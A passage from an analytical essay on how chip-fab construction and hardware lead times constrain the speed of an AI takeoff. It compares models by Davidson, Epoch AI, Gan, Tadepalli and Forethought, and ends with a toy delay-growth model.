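Better fault-finding could also raise output somewhat. Patel assumes that EUV machines run 90% of the time. If searching for faults causes a quarter of the downtime and AI cuts that part by 70%, the roughly 340 machines in use at the end of 2026 would produce about 2% more, equivalent to 7 extra machines. Even if the machines never stopped, the gain would equal only about 38 machines, just over half of ASML's planned output for 2026.

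These results come from today's tools, so they don't set a limit on what future AI could do. So far, though, a 50-fold speed-up in one calculation has produced a much smaller gain for the factory.

### What robots could add

Chipmakers are already planning for fabs with very few workers. Samsung wants unmanned fabs by 2030, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). In November, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were developing common standards for charging factory robots, according to *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026). Such robots might raise the output of existing fabs, but they wouldn't make construction faster.

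Construction robots could save much more time. If 6,000 robots each worked at a human pace for 7,000 hours a year, they could do the work on a large fab in 9 to 11 months, less than a third of the time 6,000 people working normal hours would need.

The next table gives a rough estimate of the time from the start of construction to full output. For AI alone, it assumes that builders everywhere match the one Taiwanese project that took about 20 months. With robots, it allows a year for construction, which leaves some time for concrete to harden and for tests. The table also assumes that AI halves the ramp by helping engineers remove about twice as many defects in each round.

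| Stage | Today, by Wei's figures | AI alone | AI with robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and tool installation | 24 to 36 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| Ramp | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Total | 36 to 60 months | 26 to 32 months | 18 to 24 months |

With AI alone, extra fabs started in January 2027 would reach full output in 2029 instead of between 2030 and 2032. But permits and tools would have to arrive on time, because a fab that is ready in 12 months is of little use if its EUV machines take two years.

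### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Some researchers expect a much larger change, which they call an industrial explosion. Robots would build factories that make more robots, which would build more factories. The supply of labour would then grow along with the number of factories.

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. If it replaced one worker at $30 an hour and ran around the clock, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, more cautiously estimates that robots would take six months to earn enough to double their number.

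Robots also need factories, metal and electricity, so Binder looked at the economy as a whole. He used US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He found that it could double about once a year with present-day production methods. Part 3 allows those methods to change, which shortens the estimated doubling time to four to eight months.

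Part 3 also uses a simple equation to show how construction delays affect growth:

r = g × exp(−r × L)

Here g is the growth rate if new factories started work immediately, L is the delay in years, and r is the actual growth rate. The table uses Binder's rate of about 0.79 a year for robots that work around the clock and then doubles it.

| Delay | Doubling time at g = 0.79 | Doubling time at g = 1.58 |
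| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 15 months |

Making the economy twice as productive halves its doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by only about 30% if there is a two-year delay. Delays therefore matter more as growth gets faster. However, a two-year building project counts as a delay of only about one year because builders use the money and materials gradually.

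An economy that doubles every year wouldn't necessarily double its output of advanced chips every year. Readers of Part 1 raised this objection, and one suggested that older chips would be easier to scale up than those that need EUV. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. But he admitted that he hadn't studied the problem in detail, and that it might not be visible in his data if chipmaking is grouped into a larger industry.

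Jones and Tonetti are much more sceptical about fast growth in general. In their preliminary model, automation makes the economy only 4% larger by 2040 than it would be if growth didn't speed up, because "weak links", tasks that improve slowly, hold back everything that depends on them. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers who no longer had other jobs could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works much less well for tasks like polishing EUV mirrors than for tasks people can learn quickly.

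Biology suggests that much faster copying is possible in principle. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by Forethought, proposed building robots from living tissue, since fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also uses fruit flies to show how fast growth could be at its peak, but notes that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning approval. No one has built anything like such a robot, so we can learn little from the comparison about the next generation of fabs.

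The change would also be slow at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from today's American economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth. It finds that after full automation, energy production would take about four to five years to double, and the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year.

Chipmakers wouldn't have to wait that long for robots. Twenty fabs would need only 120,000 at 6,000 per site, and chipmakers could outbid most other buyers. They could probably have enough robots well before they had enough EUV machines to fill the fabs.

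## How do models of AI takeoff represent hardware delays?

Models of AI takeoff differ on whether research by AI can affect hardware. In some, it can improve chips after a delay of about a year. In others, computing power grows on a fixed schedule or stays constant, so AI's work on chips has no effect on it.

The choice of assumption matters most for a takeoff that lasts a few years. Almost no new chips could arrive during a three-month takeoff under any of these assumptions, and a delay of two or three years would make little difference to a takeoff that lasts twenty.

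### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He measures progress by the effective compute of the largest training run, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

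Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Going from 20% to full automation takes about eight years in a simple calculation that assumes no help from AI. When AI speeds up the research, his best-guess inputs give five years, and the median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is three years.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate equations for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. AI gradually takes over tasks in all three, so better AI leads to better hardware, which leads to better AI. Better chips raise computation per dollar. More chips appear in the model as higher spending, because Davidson uses spending as a stand-in for the number of chips and ignores the higher prices a shortage would bring.

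Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the returns to hardware research by dividing the growth rate of price-performance by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. The growth rates in the table are continuous, so they differ slightly from yearly percentages.

| Period | Growth of price-performance | Growth of cumulative research | Doublings of price-performance per doubling of research |
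| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 to 2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Whole period, 1970 to 2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| GPUs only, 2006 to 2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses 5.2, and the model lowers it as chips approach physical limits. Even the lowest figure in the table is high, but many past gains came from new process nodes, each of which needed new tools and fabs, so these figures don't show how much research could achieve on a fixed process. Davidson also counts all semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022. He notes that counting only work on AI chips would leave more room for fast growth at first, so the model may underestimate short-term progress and overestimate long-term progress.

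### Two lags before better chips arrive

One lag in the model comes from the slow build-up of research rather than from factories. Davidson expects spending on hardware research to grow about 17% a year once governments and companies see how valuable AI is, up from about 5%. But chip quality in the model depends on all the research done so far, and a few years of higher spending add little to decades of past work. Cumulative research takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth, and price-performance takes more than ten years to reach its new pace.

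AI could remove most of this lag by doing far more research at once. Suppose cumulative research normally grows by 5% a year and AI suddenly multiplies the yearly amount by ten. Cumulative research would then grow by 50% in the first year. At 5.2 doublings of improvement in designs per doubling of cumulative research, designs would improve about eightfold that year instead of by 29%. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

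Davidson estimates that unlimited AI researchers could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold with no extra equipment, though he calls this a wild guess. The same arithmetic would then give an 11,000-fold improvement in a year. That is over a hundred times what Forethought thinks possible within the current paradigm, so the historical relationship clearly can't be extrapolated that far. Chip research also needs trials in a fab, so a hundredfold speed-up without more equipment looks very optimistic.

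The second lag is the physical delay between a chip's design and its commercial release, which the model sets to one year by default. The low setting is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make almost immediately, and the high setting is 2.5 years, for improvements that need a new fab. The default is an average over both kinds.

A one-year delay is about right for a finished design on an existing process. The high setting looks too short for a new fab, which takes three to five years to reach full output, and far too short for a new process, which takes five to seven. The model partly offsets this because new chips still take months or years after release to become a large part of the world's supply.

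If price-performance grew at a steady rate, the length of this delay wouldn't affect growth at all. Buyers would always get chips that were one or two years behind the best designs, and those chips would improve at the same rate as the designs. The delay matters when progress accelerates, as it does in Davidson's simulations:

| Years before AI could do all cognitive work | Median doubling time of price-performance | Median doubling time of software quality |
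| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

If the delay were a year longer and nothing else changed, the hardware figures would all shift about a year later. A year before full automation, price-performance would be doubling every 1.2 years instead of every 0.3 years. More of the progress would have to come from software, and takeoff would take somewhat longer.

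The fastest hardware figure, a doubling of price-performance every three and a half months, is hard to reconcile with how fabs work. A wafer takes four to six months to become an accelerator, so at that pace every chip would be more than one doubling out of date when it left the factory, and designers would have to replace each product almost as soon as it went on sale.

Davidson tested which inputs affect takeoff speed most, and the hardware delay was not among the top seven. The computing power needed to train fully capable AI had the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and full automation. The delay ranked low partly because he tested only a narrow range of values for it. It might have ranked higher if that range had included the five to seven years needed for a new process.

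### How fast the model lets chip production grow

Davidson expects the number of chips to grow by 25% a year once demand is very strong, doubling about every three years. He based this on several rough comparisons, including TSMC's revenue growth, wartime munitions production and fab construction times, which he found to be two to five years. He would be surprised by a continuous growth rate below 10% or above 40%.

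The guess has held up well. It matches TSMC's own figure for N3 and N5 capacity, which the company has since called too low. Production of AI wafers grew much faster, but mainly by using capacity that had gone to other products.

Davidson allows for a similar shift in the share of the world's computing power that goes into the largest training run. For example, a company could agree with TSMC or Nvidia to buy most of a year's output and train a model with 100 times as much computing power as any before it. This would not require a new fab. Such a shift is one way his model can produce a takeoff of under a year despite slow chip production.

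### GATE makes fast expansion expensive

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), also lets research improve both hardware and software. But it represents slow supply partly through adjustment costs, which companies in the model pay when they expand their computing power or other capital. Users can change the size of these costs and the physical limit on hardware efficiency.

In the usual textbook version of an adjustment cost, the extra expense rises with the square of the speed of expansion. If expanding computing power by 20% in a year adds $4 billion, expanding it by 40% adds $16 billion. Higher adjustment costs therefore spread investment over more years, so computing power grows more slowly and AI takes longer to automate work.

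This is a reasonable way to describe an industry that is already expanding. Chipmakers can increase output by paying for overtime, converting old lines and outbidding other buyers for tools, but each extra wafer costs more than the last.

An adjustment cost alone works less well for modeling a sudden surge in demand, because it lets a company that pays enough get some extra computing power immediately. Under a fixed delay, the first extra fab produces nothing for two or three years, however much its owner spends. TSMC needed more than a year to start production in Arizona even after the building was finished.

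### What if compute grows on its own path?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a takeoff too short for new fabs to matter much. It estimates that AI progressing at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

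An 18-month takeoff that began in mid-2027 would end around the start of 2029, but a fab begun on the first day wouldn't reach full output until between 2030 and 2032. Chips that AI designed in the first few months could just about arrive before the takeoff ended, but the next generation would arrive too late.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model around this 18-month estimate. In the model, AI speeds up AI research but has no effect on hardware. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so it grows eightfold during the takeoff. The speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and AI at the end of the takeoff makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start does.

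One consequence is that a lab that waits needs a smaller share of its computing power to make the same progress. A lab normally uses half its computing power to make AI more capable. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much computing power and needs only an eighth of that larger amount to follow the same path. Gan suggests using the rest for safety research.

The table shows how much this depends on hardware. The first row is Gan's scenario, and the others come from solving Gan's equations with the same starting speed but slower growth. The second row uses the growth of the world's AI computing power in the year to mid-2026. The third uses the slower growth that would remain if AI's share of advanced wafers stopped rising.

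| Growth of computing power | Growth over 18 months | Length of takeoff | Share of computing power a lab needs if it starts a year late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold a year | 8 times | 18 months | 13% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 4.2 times | 20 months | 19% |
| 1.7-fold a year | 2.2 times | 24 months | 29% |
| None | None | 32 months | 50% |

Even if no new chips arrived, takeoff in the model would last less than three years. Hardware has such a small effect because research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. If it rose in direct proportion instead, and the model were still set to give 18 months in Gan's scenario, freezing the chip supply would lengthen takeoff to about five years.

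*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses the same growth of compute to study an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly breaks the agreement can catch up. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the leader if it broke the agreement at the start, but 5.74 months if it did so after two years.

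In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the agreement as long as the follower needs at least 6.89 months, which is true until month 18.9. If slower chip supply meant that computing power grew 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, that point would come at about month 29 under the same equations, about 10 months later.

The rate of fourfold a year is probably too high for a long pause. Gan takes it from the growth since the early 2010s in the computing power used to train AI models, which was so fast partly because labs spent more and bought a larger share of the world's chips. Over the five-year pause in one plan Gan discusses, computing power would grow about a thousandfold at that rate, compared with about 120-fold at 2.6-fold a year.

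Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. If the earlier trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Going from OpenAI's $15 billion of hardware to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps, so a single extra wait would explain only about two of those five years. The rest presumably comes from companies waiting to see the returns on one project before they commit to the next, which would make the delays add up.

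### Can more researchers make up for missing chips?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds computing power fixed throughout, arguing that hardware is unlikely to be part of the feedback over the short periods modeled. Better software alone keeps AI progress accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

In this model, progress accelerates only if AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task and to do each task with less computing power. The return on each of these improvements must be above 1, meaning that doubling the research more than doubles the result. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

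The 49% may be too high, however, because the model includes only the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips for their experiments. If they can't learn much without more experiments, a hardware delay would slow software progress too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which describes how easily one can replace the other. They examined how the mix of staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, whereas if it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power.

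The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when computing power was measured directly, but about zero when it was measured by the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models.

Suppose AI multiplies a lab's research labour by 100 while the lab waits for new chips. If labour and computing power start out equally important, useful research effort grows about 35-fold when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, but doesn't grow at all when it is zero. Hardware delays would barely hold back a software takeoff in the first case but would determine its speed in the second.

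Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to guess many of the salaries. They also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which keeps the number of large experiments constant. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work in much larger models, and AI might get better at making such predictions. Labs could then manage with their existing chips for longer.

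### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay, and expects them to start one after another. In the first, AI improves AI software; in the second, it improves chip technology; and in the third, AI and robots build more chip factories.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. The odds in the table are for each loop on its own after full automation and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

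| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to change the factories, then many months to make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

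The loop with the longest delay has the best odds because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. Doubling the number of software researchers may not double progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Forethought's odds rise to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops work together, and to about 90% when all three do.

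Forethought bases its odds for chip technology on the same history that Davidson used, in which price-performance doubled about five times for each doubling of research. It expects fewer doublings from now on, because AI would at first add only thinking, without more laboratories and equipment, and because chips are closer to their limits. It still thinks more than one doubling per doubling of research is likely.

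The stated delay of "many months" for chip technology is a fair estimate for a new design on an existing production line, but not for a new manufacturing process. It is too short for most of the millionfold improvement, because everything beyond the first hundredfold would need very different hardware.

Hardware delays could therefore produce an uneven takeoff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down. The hardware loops drive progress later, fairly slowly at first and eventually extremely fast. In another, software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate progress, which continues at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated factories speed it up.

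Some tasks in these loops may stay hard to automate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others that covers both hardware and software research. In that model, progress could still accelerate sharply if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

### A toy model of delayed growth

The following toy model is the author's own. It applies Binder's argument about factory delays to AI computing power:

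x′(t) = r · x(t − L)

Here x is the amount of AI computing power and x′ is how fast it grows. L is the delay in years, and r is how much new computing power each unit of AI computing power can create in a year. The computing power that arrives today depends on how much there was L years ago, when work on the new hardware began.

If x grows at a steady rate g, the equation becomes the one Binder uses, g = r · exp(−gL). Its solution is

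g = W(rL) / L

W(x) is the Lambert function, the number w for which w × exp(w) = x. It rises very slowly for large x. For example, W(6) is about 1.4 and W(60) is only about 3.0.

The table compares r = 2 with r = 20, so AI in the last column is ten times as productive. The delays are roughly the times needed to train a new model, make a new chip on an existing line, build a fab and develop a process.

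| Delay | Growth rate at r = 2 (doubling time) | Growth rate at r = 20 (doubling time) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 (4 months) | 20 (13 days) |
| 3 months | 1.4 (6 months) | 5.3 (under 2 months) |
| 1 year | 0.85 (10 months) | 2.2 (4 months) |
| 3 years | 0.48 (17 months) | 1.0 (8 months) |
| 5 years | 0.35 (24 months) | 0.68 (12 months) |

AI that is ten times as productive makes computing power grow ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only about twice as fast with a three-year delay. At r = 20, cutting the delay from three years to one raises growth as much as the tenfold rise in productivity did. Very capable AI would therefore have a strong reason to work on shortening the delays.

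The formula gives only the long-run rate. If AI became much more productive in January 2027 and every project took three years, no extra computing power would arrive until January 2030.

The model also has only one delay, while real hardware has several. Suppose AI could add computing power through a one-year loop and a three-year loop, each with r = 2. The growth rate would be about 0.92, only slightly above the 0.85 from the one-year loop alone. The faster loop dominates until chip designs can no longer be improved on a fixed process. At a rate of 0.85, a tenfold improvement would be used up in less than three years, and growth would then fall to the 0.48 of the slower loop.

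Keeping r constant also leaves out other changes. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, which would lower r, while better software would raise it. Shortages of memory, electricity or money could also stop growth well before the formula predicts.

The toy model's most important omission is a single large jump in chip design. The model starts with no factories, so all new computing power must come from projects that AI began L years earlier. In reality, AI could send a better design to factories that are already running.

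Suppose the world has one unit of AI computing power and its fabs add 1.6 units a year. If AI found a design with ten times the performance per wafer, and every production line switched to it at once, the fabs would add 16 units the next year and the total would grow 17-fold. In the toy model, with a three-year delay and r = 20, it would grow only 2.7-fold.
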